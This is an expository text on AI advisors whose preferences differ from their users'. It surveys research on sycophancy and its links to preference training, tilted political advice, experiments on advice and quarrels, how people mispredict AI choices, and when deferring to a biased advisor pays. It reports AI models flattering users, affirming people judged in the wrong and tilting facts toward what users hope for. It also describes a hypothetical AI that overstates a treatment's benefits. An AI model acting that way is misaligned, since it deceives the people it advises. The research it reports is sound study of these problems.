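Suppose two savers would both do best with 0.4 of their savings in stocks. One is inclined to hold 0.6 and the other 0.2, and a sycophantic advisor tells each that her plan sounds right. Both enjoy the conversation, but each loses 0.04 by following the advice. The advisor has satisfied a preference about the conversation at the expense of a preference about money. Its bias is +0.2 for one saver and −0.2 for the other, so the average bias is zero, as it was when three savers received the same default.

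Agreement does no harm when the user's plan is already right for her. But a sycophantic advisor would also agree if the plan were wrong for her, so its agreement is little evidence that the plan is right.

### How approval can train an advisor to agree

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. In this last stage, called preference training, people judge answers before anyone has acted on them. If they tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the training rewards agreement.

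*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises an early study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that five AI assistants matched users' views, gave way on factual matters and repeated users' errors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same study found that people, and models trained to imitate their judgements, often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. More recently, participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated a strongly sycophantic chatbot 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one 3.66.

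Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree more with false beliefs. The training gives each answer a score and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user scores *g* points more than every answer that corrects her. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(*s* × *g*),

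where *s* is how strongly the training pursues the score. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time before this stage, and *g* is 1. It will agree 54% of the time if *s* is 1, and 76% if *s* is 2. A model that began by agreeing only 1% of the time would reach just 3% and 7%. The training amplifies a habit that the model already has, and it has little effect on a model that is sure of its facts.

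Real scores vary within each group of answers. When *s* is large, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeable answers, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing.

Yang and colleagues dispute that preference training is the main cause. They tested three small open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. One of these measures sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating the user or accepting her premises. The models scored 41% to 53% on it after learning to predict text, about 75% to 84% after imitating example answers, and 74% to 87% when finished. Across all three benchmarks, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

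This is evidence against blaming a single stage of training, but approval could still have an effect at an earlier stage, because developers choose example answers that someone considers good. Commercial models may also differ from these three models. Shapira and colleagues point to a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed lapses in its models' behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term approval.

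AI models' tendency to agree with their users is widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the posters' actions 51% of the time on average. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models, including leading ones from September 2026, on 60 standard requests for advice. Every model gave more arguments for the option the user was leaning toward than against it, and this imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024.

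### Political advice that aims to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses an AI that knows more than its user about some fact that matters to her. The AI cares about both accuracy and how well off she thinks she is, so it tilts its message towards what she would like to believe.

A simplified example shows how this can mislead her. Suppose a tariff will create either no jobs or 10,000, and the advisor reports

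(1 − *t*) × the true number + *t* × the number the user hopes for.

Let *t* be one half. A supporter of the tariff hopes for 10,000, so she hears 5,000 when the truth is zero and 10,000 when the truth is 10,000. An opponent hopes for zero, so he hears zero when the truth is zero and 5,000 when the truth is 10,000. If both are naive and take the advisor at its word, their estimates will differ by 5,000 jobs whatever the truth is. Egorov and Sonin find that naive users mistake this accommodation for information, which polarises their factual beliefs.

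A sophisticated supporter knows about the tilt, so she understands that "5,000" means zero. She still learns less than she would from an honest advisor, because the tilt halves the distance between the two messages. Suppose loose wording can move any figure by up to 3,000 in either direction. An honest advisor's figure would be at most 3,000 when the truth is zero and at least 7,000 when it is 10,000, so she could always tell which was true. The tilted figure would be between 2,000 and 8,000 when the truth is zero and between 7,000 and 13,000 when it is 10,000, so a figure of 7,500 could mean either.

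In Egorov and Sonin's model, users' sophistication can help them interpret the AI's messages but can also lead the AI to send less useful ones. Similarly, advisors in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosing their incentive. The AI also gives less informative and more tilted advice to users who know less, even though they need the facts most.

Egorov and Sonin find that distortion is greatest for people whose hopes and beliefs point in different directions, rather than for those whose hopes and beliefs agree, as in an echo chamber. The example suggests why. If a supporter hopes for 10,000 jobs but correctly expects none, the tilted message can mislead her by replacing an accurate belief with a more pleasant one. A supporter who already expects 10,000 has little to gain from more good news, and if the truth is zero, hearing "5,000" still moves her closer to it.

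Researchers can use the same distinction to test an advisor. They can't change what a tariff does, but they can separately change what the user says she hopes for and what she says she expects. In the example, raising the hoped-for number from zero to 10,000 while holding everything else fixed moves the message by 5,000, so *t* is one half and the message moves only half as much as the facts do. Egorov and Sonin show that varying preferences and prior beliefs independently can also recover the AI's responsiveness to facts in their full model. Varying only the user's party wouldn't work, because supporters of different parties tend to differ in both preferences and prior beliefs.

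*AI Pandering* found that ChatGPT adapts political content to the user. The effect was strongest for personas with extreme views, and ChatGPT sometimes encouraged them to act on those views. But an extreme persona is likely to combine strong hopes with matching beliefs, so this result doesn't show which of the two ChatGPT was responding to.

### An experiment with 30 decisions

If users took sycophantic advice at face value, it should push people with opposite inclinations further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 American adults in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and an investment fund, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax someone owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot used GPT-4o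 or GPT-5.2, and the suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

The researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the options and had another model record which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised in a conversation supported the participant's leaning. The chatbot was also more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

Yet the advice brought people's choices closer together. Among participants who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The overall pattern also held for moral decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap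 to widen.

A sycophantic version of the chatbot, instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, raised the share of considerations supporting that leaning to 77%. With this version, the convergence in people's choices almost disappeared, but their choices were no further apart than those of people who had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain these results with a model in which users expect some sycophancy and discount it. Suppose two savers are inclined to hold 0.7 and 0.3 in stocks, and the advisor's information points to 0.5. It tilts its advice by 0.1 towards each saver, recommending 0.6 and 0.4. If both know about the tilt, each works out that the information says 0.5. If they give this the same weight as their own view, they choose 0.6 and 0.4, which halves the gap. In general,

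change in gap = weight on advice × [2 × (actual tilt − expected tilt) − initial gap].

Naive savers who expect no tilt choose 0.65 and 0.35, so even they converge a little. Their choices would move apart only if the unexpected tilt exceeded 0.2, half the initial gap. This model is more optimistic than Egorov and Sonin's because the tilt shifts the message without making it less responsive to the facts.

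Some of the data support this account. Convergence was greater when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more facts, but not when the conversation lasted longer. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount its flattery. These are only correlations, since the researchers did not assign people to be regular users or choose which facts came up.

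Convergence also does not necessarily improve decisions. The model assumes that both users are looking for the same right answer, which is true of a tax bill. But if the two savers are best off with 0.7 and 0.3, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 gives each of them a loss of 0.01. Like the savers who received one default recommendation, they would be pulled towards a middle that suits neither. The chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. In the other tasks, the main sign of a benefit is that people felt more confident they had made the best decision for themselves, but flattery could also produce that confidence.

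### Where experiments find harm

Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects quarrels. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The sycophantic AI affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Two other experiments, with 1,605 participants, used imagined conflicts and found larger effects in the same direction.

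| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No AI | Choices in 30 tasks | Opposite leanings converged by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic chatbot | No AI | Choices in 30 tasks | No detectable change |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Non-sycophantic AI | Feeling of being in the right | About 25% higher |
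| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Non-sycophantic AI | Willingness to repair the relationship | About 10% lower |

The two sets of results are compatible, because an ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice and still worse than a franker chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, so their experiment can't show whether people would have been better off with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared two chatbots, which is the closer parallel to that experiment, and there too the more sycophantic one left people closer to their original leaning.

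Another difference is that one experiment recorded decisions, most of them for real money, while the other recorded attitudes and intentions. When the user asks about a quarrel, the advisor also gets only one side's account and has few facts of its own to add, so its advice contains less information to offset the flattery.

People may fail to discount an AI's advice in this setting too, even when they know the AI is sycophantic. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on advice about relationship conflicts. The warnings changed what people thought of the AI, but did not make them meaningfully more willing to repair the relationship or less sure that they were right.

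All of these conversations were short. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also cites research in which sycophantic AI made people's interactions with others less satisfying over time.

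### Which preferences should advice serve?

Calling these effects harmful assumes that the users wanted something other than reassurance. A user can have several kinds of preference, and advice that serves one may frustrate another. Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother and tells a chatbot that she wants support, which is her stated preference. She keeps returning to whichever chatbot takes her side, which suggests a revealed preference for agreement. Her informed preference might be to apologise, if she knew that her brother had just lost his job. Her reflective preference is the one she would endorse after thinking about what sort of sister she wants to be.

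The strongest case for respecting what the user says she wants starts with her authority over her own values. No expert can tell her what her values should be, as Aumann observed of tastes, and she will live with the outcome. An advisor's view of what she would want if she knew more is only a guess, and like advisor D's guess about the patient, it may be hard to correct. She can also check the advice against what she said. If the advisor could instead serve what she "really" wants, it could recommend almost anything and claim that she would want it if she knew more.

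That freedom can also lead to well-meant deception. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe an AI that pursues good outcomes and discovers that overstating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to keep taking it. They call this paternalism the mirror image of sycophancy, which deceives people to win their approval rather than for their own good. They would rule out both by making honesty a fixed limit on what an advisor may do, instead of one goal to weigh against others. An advisor could still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as a tactful doctor does.

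Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want accurate AI but reward answers that feel right to them at the time. A sycophantic advisor therefore follows their revealed preferences rather than their stated ones. An advisor can respect their stated preference for accuracy and still disagree with them.

Stated preferences may rest on false beliefs, leave out exceptions such as a very long layover, or change when someone asks the same question again. An advisor can often address these problems without overruling the user. It could tell the woman that it has heard only one side of the quarrel and ask how her brother would describe it. She may then change her mind, in which case the better-informed preference is her own. If she still wants to send her message, the advisor can help her write it.

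### Norms for the advisor's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that matching preferences is the wrong aim for a general-purpose assistant. In the paper's view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often when they have to make a choice. These preferences vary with context and change over time, and some values may not fit on a single scale. When a person's preferences conflict or change, it is unclear which ones an advisor should match. A utility function also records how a person ranks outcomes but not her reasons, which are what she would reconsider if she changed her mind.

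Some researchers propose that an assistant should meet the standards of its role instead of trying to match its user's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A pharmacist, for example, should mention a dangerous drug interaction even if the customer would rather not hear about it. A similar norm for AI advisors might require them to state the main risk of any plan they endorse. An advisor that followed this norm could not withhold the risk to win approval, and an inspector could check its compliance without knowing anyone's utility function.

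The difficulty is deciding who writes the norms. An operator deciding alone could define good advice to suit its sponsors, which is one reason to involve everyone affected. Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation could endorse the participants' bad values. They would instead fix requirements for competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law in advance, and let users' values decide the many legitimate trade-offs that remain.

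Preferences remain relevant to advice under both proposals. A norm can require an advisor to recommend a suitable share of stocks, but which share is suitable depends on how the saver feels about risk. Role norms are more useful for deciding how an advisor should treat her, such as what it must disclose and when it should ask a question, than for choosing between two honest recommendations.

### When the user has no settled preference

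Sometimes the user has no ranking for the advisor to match. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for his mother. Even if he had known exactly what each choice would achieve, he might have found neither better.

This is different from being indifferent, and slightly improving one option can reveal the difference. The same test can be used on a language model that answers "no preference". Suppose the student could contribute a little more to the war. If he still has no preference, the options are incommensurable, meaning neither is better and they are not equal. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the two original options the same number and the improved one a higher number, which would mean he prefers the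 improved option to the other.

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices like the student's. One common method multiplies the score for each goal by a weight and adds up the results, so it always produces a winner or an exact tie. Another method lists every option that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. That list would include both of the student's options, but it would also include pairs where anyone would clearly prefer one option. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A language model can describe a choice as hard without being able to distinguish hard choices from easy ones.

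People often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a new preference. Wang doubts that an AI agent can do this, rather than pick arbitrarily, unless it has the autonomy to change its own objectives. This is a greater problem for delegation than for advice, because a user who receives advice can still deliberate himself.

But advice can also interrupt his deliberation. If he happened to mention the army first, a sycophantic advisor might supply reasons to enlist, and an advisor with a strong ranking of its own might push him either way. He could come to prefer whatever it recommended. It would then be impossible to measure his welfare loss, because he had no earlier preference to judge the result against. Before recommending anything, a more careful advisor would ask him whether the small improvement changed his answer. If it didn't, the advisor could explain what he would give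 up with each choice and leave the ranking to him.

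## Can users tell how far an advisor's preferences are from their own?

A user can correct for an advisor's bias only if she knows roughly how large it is, and real users have to guess. Few of the book buyers noticed their chatbot's bias, but they were choosing books and weren't trying to judge the chatbot. Other experiments have asked people directly what an AI would choose, or which of several AI advisors they would rather consult.

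### Predicting an AI's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people predict an AI's choices. In January 2025, 300 American adults made nine choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, using tokens that they could convert into dollars. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose in the same problems when told to act for a human user. They saw the AI's instructions and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. The AI had no information about the individual participants.

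| Problem | Average human choice | Average prediction of the AI's choice | AI's actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 100 tokens to give to a stranger | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Share of 200 tokens to bet on an even chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that is as good as 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
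| Chance of cooperating in a game where defecting always pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |

GPT-4o was more generous and patient than the participants, but far less cooperative in the game. In all nine problems, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. In eight of them, people correctly predicted the direction in which the AI would differ from humans. In the ninth, a bet with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, they expected the AI to bet more than humans did, but it bet less.

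### Two errors in one formula

He and colleagues separate two mistakes. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting the AI to choose like an average person, and self-projection means expecting it to choose like oneself. Their formula for a person's prediction contains both:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × *b*.

Here *b* is the AI's choice minus the average human choice, so it measures the AI's bias relative to people in general rather than to one user. The parameter *r* is the share of that bias people anticipate, and ρ is how strongly a person's own taste affects her prediction. Someone who understood the AI perfectly would have an *r* of 1 and a ρ of 0, and her prediction would equal the AI's choice.

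Across the nine problems, the estimates of *r* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and those of ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. The estimates of *r* are slightly too high because the method compares distances and ignores direction. For example, it gives an *r* of 0.15 for the 35% bet, even though the average prediction had moved away from the AI's choice.

In the first giving problem, people gave 27.3 tokens on average and the AI gave 48.9, so *b* was 21.6. With an *r* of 0.20, people anticipated only about 4.3 tokens of this difference. With ρ estimated at 0.35, a participant who would give nothing should predict that the AI gives 0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 27.3 + 4.3, or about 22 tokens. One who would give 50 should predict about 40.

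The participant who would give nothing thinks the AI is 22 tokens more generous than she is, when the true difference is 49. The one who would give 50 thinks the AI is 10 tokens less generous than he is, although the two would give almost the same amount. People underestimate the difference when their tastes are far from the AI's, and may see one that barely exists when their tastes are close.

To check whether participants were just repeating their own earlier answers, He and colleagues added a tenth problem, about giving away part of 200 tokens, in which participants only predicted the AI's choice. People who had been generous in the other giving problems still predicted a more generous AI, while their choices about risk explained much less of the variation in predictions. This suggests that they were projecting a trait, such as generosity, and not just copying a number.

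### How misjudging the gap leads to too much reliance

He and colleagues also modeled how these errors affect decisions. The best action for a user is the sum of the state and her personal taste, θ, which is zero for the average person. She knows her taste but not the state. She can act on her taste alone, pay to learn the state, or leave the choice to an AI that knows the state but ignores her taste and adds a bias. The model describes delegation, but it also applies to a user who follows a recommendation without checking it.

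If the AI errs equally in both directions across problems, her true expected loss from relying on it is the average of *b*² plus θ². She expects to lose only

*r*² × (average of *b*²) + (1 − ρ)² × θ².

Since *r* is below 1 and ρ is above 0, she underestimates the loss and relies on the AI too often. (The generous participant's opposite mistake cancels out here, because the AI is too generous in some problems and too mean in others.)

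A better-aligned AI can make a user worse off if she underestimates its bias. Suppose a user with average tastes anticipates only a fifth of any bias. She loses 1 on average if she acts without knowing the state, and more than that if she learns the state herself. When the AI's bias is 6, she thinks it is 1.2 and expects to lose 1.44 by relying on the AI, so she decides alone and loses 1. If an update cuts the bias to 4, she thinks it is 0.8 and expects to lose 0.64, so she relies on the AI and loses 16.

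The user would have done better to ignore both versions of the AI, but the improvement was just large enough to persuade her to rely on the new one. A user who judged the bias correctly would never lose from such an update, and neither would one who followed a fixed rule about when to rely on the AI.

Self-projection has another odd consequence. Suppose the AI has no bias relative to the average person, and users have a ρ of 0.4. Acting alone still gives them a loss of 1, and learning the state is still not worthwhile.

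| Distance of the user's taste from the average | Loss she expects from relying on the AI | What she does | Her actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | Relies on the AI | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | Relies on the AI | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 1.44 | Decides alone | 1.00 |

The user with the most unusual taste loses less than the moderately unusual user at 1.5, because she can see that the AI would not suit her and decides alone. The user at 1.5 would also lose only 1 if she decided alone, but she hands the choice to the AI because she thinks it is more like her than it is. These results come from the model, not the experiment, in which participants could not hand a choice to the AI.

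Unlike the participants, people who ask for advice also see the recommendation before they act. In the giving problem, someone who wants to keep her tokens and hears "give 49" can see that the advisor's preferences differ from hers. When the advice also depends on facts she does not know, the recommendation alone is not enough to show this. If the saver's advisor recommends 0.5, she cannot tell how much of that number reflects likely returns and how much reflects the advisor's taste for risk. Suppose her own taste is average, the true bias is 0.1, and she anticipates a fifth of it. She subtracts 0.02 and chooses 0.48 when 0.4 would be best. Her loss is 0.0064, almost two-thirds of what she would lose by following the advice exactly.

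### Newer models and more experience

GPT-4o is now an old model, and He and colleagues had it answer with a number without reasoning first, so its choices are weak evidence about current advisors. Even models of the same period differed widely. Given the same 100 tokens, GPT-4o mini gave away 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing. People's average prediction of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini but far off for the two Gemini models. So *r* depends on which AI people are predicting, and it could rise if models come to behave more as people expect.

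He and colleagues think self-projection is more likely to last. People with different tastes make different guesses about the same AI, and those guesses can't all be right, whatever the AI chooses. If a personalised advisor really does adapt to its user, though, she is partly right to expect her own taste in its advice. She could still overestimate how much of her taste it has learned.

People also mistakenly project their own choices onto each other. In September 2025, another 300 participants made the nine choices and then predicted the average choices of other participants. Averaged over the problems, self-projection onto the AI was 0.87 times as strong as self-projection onto people. The predictions about people were still far more accurate, since an average human choice is a sound starting point when predicting people. In the first giving problem, for example, this group gave 20 tokens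 on average and predicted 24.

Experience with AI did not seem to help. Participants who used AI at least two days a week, and those who paid for a subscription, projected their own tastes about as much as other participants did, and their predictions were no more accurate. The estimates rule out a large benefit but are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Ordinary use may teach people little about how far an AI's preferences are from their own, because they rarely see what it would have told someone with different tastes.

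The 11% of participants who copied text from the page during the study had prediction errors about 15% smaller than other participants', perhaps because some of them put the questions to a chatbot. A user can similarly learn her own advisor's default, rather than guess it, by asking what it would recommend to a stranger before she tells it anything about herself.

In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, some people misjudged whether their past choices or their written instructions would guide an AI better. Their mistakes came from wrong expectations rather than carelessness. When choosing between the two AIs, 82% picked one that they expected to do at least as well as the other, and Ellis and Huang had paid them to state those expectations accurately. Even those who picked the AI with their past choices, and who were right on average about which was better, greatly overestimated its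 advantage.

### Agreement on the decision and agreement on the reasons

Advisors usually explain their recommendations, which could help a user judge whether an advisor shares her values. The explanation could also mislead her, because people can support the same decision for conflicting reasons, as with Mongin's bridge. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decision alignment (whether an advisor recommends the option that the user's values favour) from reason alignment (whether its stated reasons appeal to those values).

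The participants, 121 people in the US and the UK, first filled in a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each of its 21 items describes a person with certain values, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, a friend called Maya is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the user is exhausted and has a major presentation on Monday. Three advisors replied to every dilemma, and the participant's scores determined which reply came from which advisor. For someone who scored higher on caring for friends than on achievement, the advisors replied as follows.

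| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya has always been there for her | 31% |
| Shares only her decision | Go to the party | Handling every commitment builds a strong reputation | 29% |
| Shares only her reasons | Stay home and prepare | She can be a warmer friend when she is not worn out | 40% |

After each dilemma, participants chose which of the three advisors they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the advisor that shared only their reasons 8 and 10 percentage points more often than the other two.

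This result does not reflect a general preference for shared reasons, because the advisor with matching reasons had no detectable advantage over the other advisor that recommended going to the party. That may be because the difference in reasons was hard to see. In a preliminary check, other readers compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option and gave them an average rating of only 3.0 on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons).

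Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative to their own view if it starts from values they hold. Another possible explanation is that some participants already agreed with the advisor that was meant to oppose them. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the participant would do. Someone who values friendship above achievement may still want to stay home before a big presentation. The advisor would then be recommending what she already wants and giving her a kind reason for it, which is closer to sycophancy than to a challenge.

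The make-up of the sample gives this explanation some support. Most participants (88%) ranked care and fairness above achievement and power, so in the four dilemmas that set these values against each other, the advisor that shared only their reasons usually gave an unselfish justification for the more self-interested option. In one reply, it told the user to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics so that she could press for better conduct from the inside. Participants preferred this advisor more strongly in these four dilemmas than in the other four.

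Participants' explanations also suggest that feeling understood is a poor guide to alignment. In 31 of the 95 explanations that the researchers analysed, participants said that their preferred advisor matched their own views. Nine of these participants had preferred the fully aligned advisor, 12 the one that shared only their decision, and 10 the one that shared only their reasons.

### From asking to acting

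Participants then chose from the same three advisors, or chose none, for new tasks such as apologising to a friend, answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They did not see what the advisors would say, so they had to rely on their earlier impressions and a recap of past answers.

The preference for the advisor that shared only their reasons weakened. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance between it and the fully aligned advisor shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the latter, leaving no advisor clearly ahead. A person may enjoy reading a contrary opinion without wanting the advisor that gave it to handle her apology. But the tasks, the missing replies and the option to refuse all changed at once, so we can't attribute the shift to the advisors' greater freedom alone.

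The refusals are easier to interpret. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message for them to review, and 38% of choices about who should act for them. The consulting and acting choices involved the same six tasks, so subject matter does not explain the difference between them. The drafting choices involved different tasks. All the choices were hypothetical.

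Participants whose scores leaned more strongly towards one of the competing values were also more likely to refuse. The third of the sample with the weakest leanings refused in 16% of drafting choices, compared with 41% for the third with the strongest. Theory gives some support for such caution. Herrmann and colleagues show that when values differ, being willing to hand over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. But participants who refused also turned down the fully aligned advisor, so their refusals did not depend on which advisor was actually aligned.

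### What a questionnaire of values can establish

The Portrait Values Questionnaire records broad priorities, such as security, achievement or care for others. *Value Portrait* (2025) explains that respondents rate their similarity to a described person, rather than say how they would behave, because people do not always act on their values and may adjust their answers to what others approve of. The format is meant to reduce that adjustment, but its scores are further removed from any particular choice. A high score for security does not show whether the patient values her present condition at 60 or at 80, and whether she should have the operation depends on that number.

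Developers could still use such scores to tailor advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do this in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), using a longer version of the questionnaire that covers 19 values. They express each score relative to the person's own average, and a language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply each score by its relevance rating and tell the advisor to emphasise the two values with the highest results. Suppose a user who scores 1.2 on achievement and 0.8 on security asks about surgery. If the model rates achievement 0 and security 1 for relevance, the results are 0 and 0.8, so security shapes the advice.

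They tested this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on invented dilemmas and 152 real people's profiles. Another model rated which values each piece of advice expressed, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the person's profile. The average correlation was 0.13 without tailoring, and giving the advisor the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity did not improve it. It rose to 0.29 when the prompt contained the whole profile, 0.37 when it contained only the selected values, and 0.52 when the researchers also trained the model to express those values. The advice matched least well for people who put achievement, status or power first.

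Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they do not aim to predict what users would choose, so a correlation of 0.52 does not mean that the advice matches what the person wants. They also point out that one situation may raise different values for different people, which a single relevance rating can't capture. One patient may see surgery as a threat to her safety, and another as a question of whether she can keep caring for her children.

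Readers barely noticed the tailoring. In a study, 51 people rated how strongly pieces of advice expressed certain values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The selected values averaged 4.62 in advice tailored through the prompt and 4.44 in ordinary advice. If readers barely notice when advice is deliberately tailored to one person's values, they are unlikely to notice when it accidentally differs a little from their own.

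Asking people directly about their preferences may be unreliable because they can misjudge what drives them. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict their preferences at all. The paper suggests that people name urgency because it sounds more professional than wanting to avoid the effort of writing, and because urgent emails are stressful and therefore easier to remember.

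An advisor can therefore learn from a questionnaire which considerations a user is likely to find important, but not how she would trade them off in a given case. To learn that, it needs her choices or her answer to a specific question. Researchers need the same information. If Park and colleagues had asked participants whether they would go to Maya's party before showing them any advice, they could have seen what the people who chose the advisor that said to stay home had already wanted to do. Participants were looking for agreement if most of those people already wanted to stay home, but open to changing their minds if most had planned to go.

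## When is advice from an advisor with different preferences worth following?

A biased advisor is worth following when its bias would cause the user a smaller loss than her own ignorance would. Suppose the saver can estimate her best share of stocks, *w*, by herself, with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. If she decides alone, her expected loss is the variance of that error, 0.01. If the advisor knows *w* exactly and recommends *w* + *b*, her loss from following the advice is *b*². She should therefore follow it only if *b* is below 0.1.

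The threshold for *b* depends on how much the advisor and the person each know. If the advisor's estimates of *w* also contain random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the expected squared error from following it is *b*² + 0.0036, so *b* has to be below 0.08 for the advice to help someone whose own error is typically 0.1. A beginner whose own error is typically 0.3 would do better to follow this advisor even if *b* were 0.2, though the same advice could make an expert's decisions worse.

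The saver can also use the advice without following it exactly. The table shows her expected loss with the advisor that knows *w*.

| Bias | Decides alone | Follows the advice | Takes the best weighted average of the advice and her own estimate | Knows the bias and subtracts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0 |

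The best averages give the advice weights of 80%, 50% and 20%. Even an advisor whose bias is twice the person's typical error improves her decision slightly if she gives its advice little weight.

A rough estimate of the advisor's bias, *b*, is often enough for the person to correct for it. If the bias is 0.3 and her estimate is within 0.05 of that, her loss is at most 0.0025, while a bias of 0.1 that she doesn't suspect leads to a loss of 0.01. But an advisor that expects her to correct for its bias may send only coarse messages, and people tend to guess an AI's preferences badly.

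### Relying on an AI for every decision

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a person should let an AI decide for her. They weigh its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its preferences match hers) and its reach (which decisions and options are open to it).

If the AI shares her preferences, only its beliefs matter. A theorem from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) says that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision exactly when she "totally trusts" the AI. Total trust means that for any quantity *X* and any number *t*,

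her expectation of *X*, given that the AI expects at least *t*, is at least *t*.

An underconfident AI can pass this test. Suppose the saver thinks the market is equally likely to rise or fall. Whenever the market is going to rise, the AI puts the chance of a rise at 80%, and whenever it is going to fall, the AI puts the chance of a fall at 90%. If she learned that the AI considered a rise likely, she would be certain of one. She would expect to break even on a $1 bet on the market if she picked the side herself, but the AI would win it every time. An overconfident AI fails the test. Advisor B put the patient's chance of a successful operation at 0.9, but someone who knew that such forecasts come true 70% of the time would put it lower.

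The requirement is much harder to meet if preferences may differ too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person should hand over every decision to an AI only if, whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning the AI's beliefs and preferences, the AI would also prefer it. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and preferences and that there is a wide range of possible options.

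The condition is so strict because "every decision" includes those on which the two disagree. The patient and advisor A, for example, disagree about operations with a 70% chance of success.

### Relying on it for some decisions

Such cases may be rare in a limited set of decisions, or the AI's knowledge may make up for them. Suppose a patient considers every chance of an operation's success from 0 to 1 equally likely, but the AI knows the true chance. Without advice, she would decline the operation, because declining is worth 80 to her and the operation is worth only 50 on average.

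| Chance of success above which the AI operates | Average value to the patient of letting it decide |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (same as hers) | 82 |
| 0.7 | 81.5 |
| 0.6 (advisor A) | 80 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 |

An AI with a switching point of 0.7 is worth relying on despite its different preferences. Advisor A is at the threshold, where the benefit of its knowledge equals the harm from its bias.

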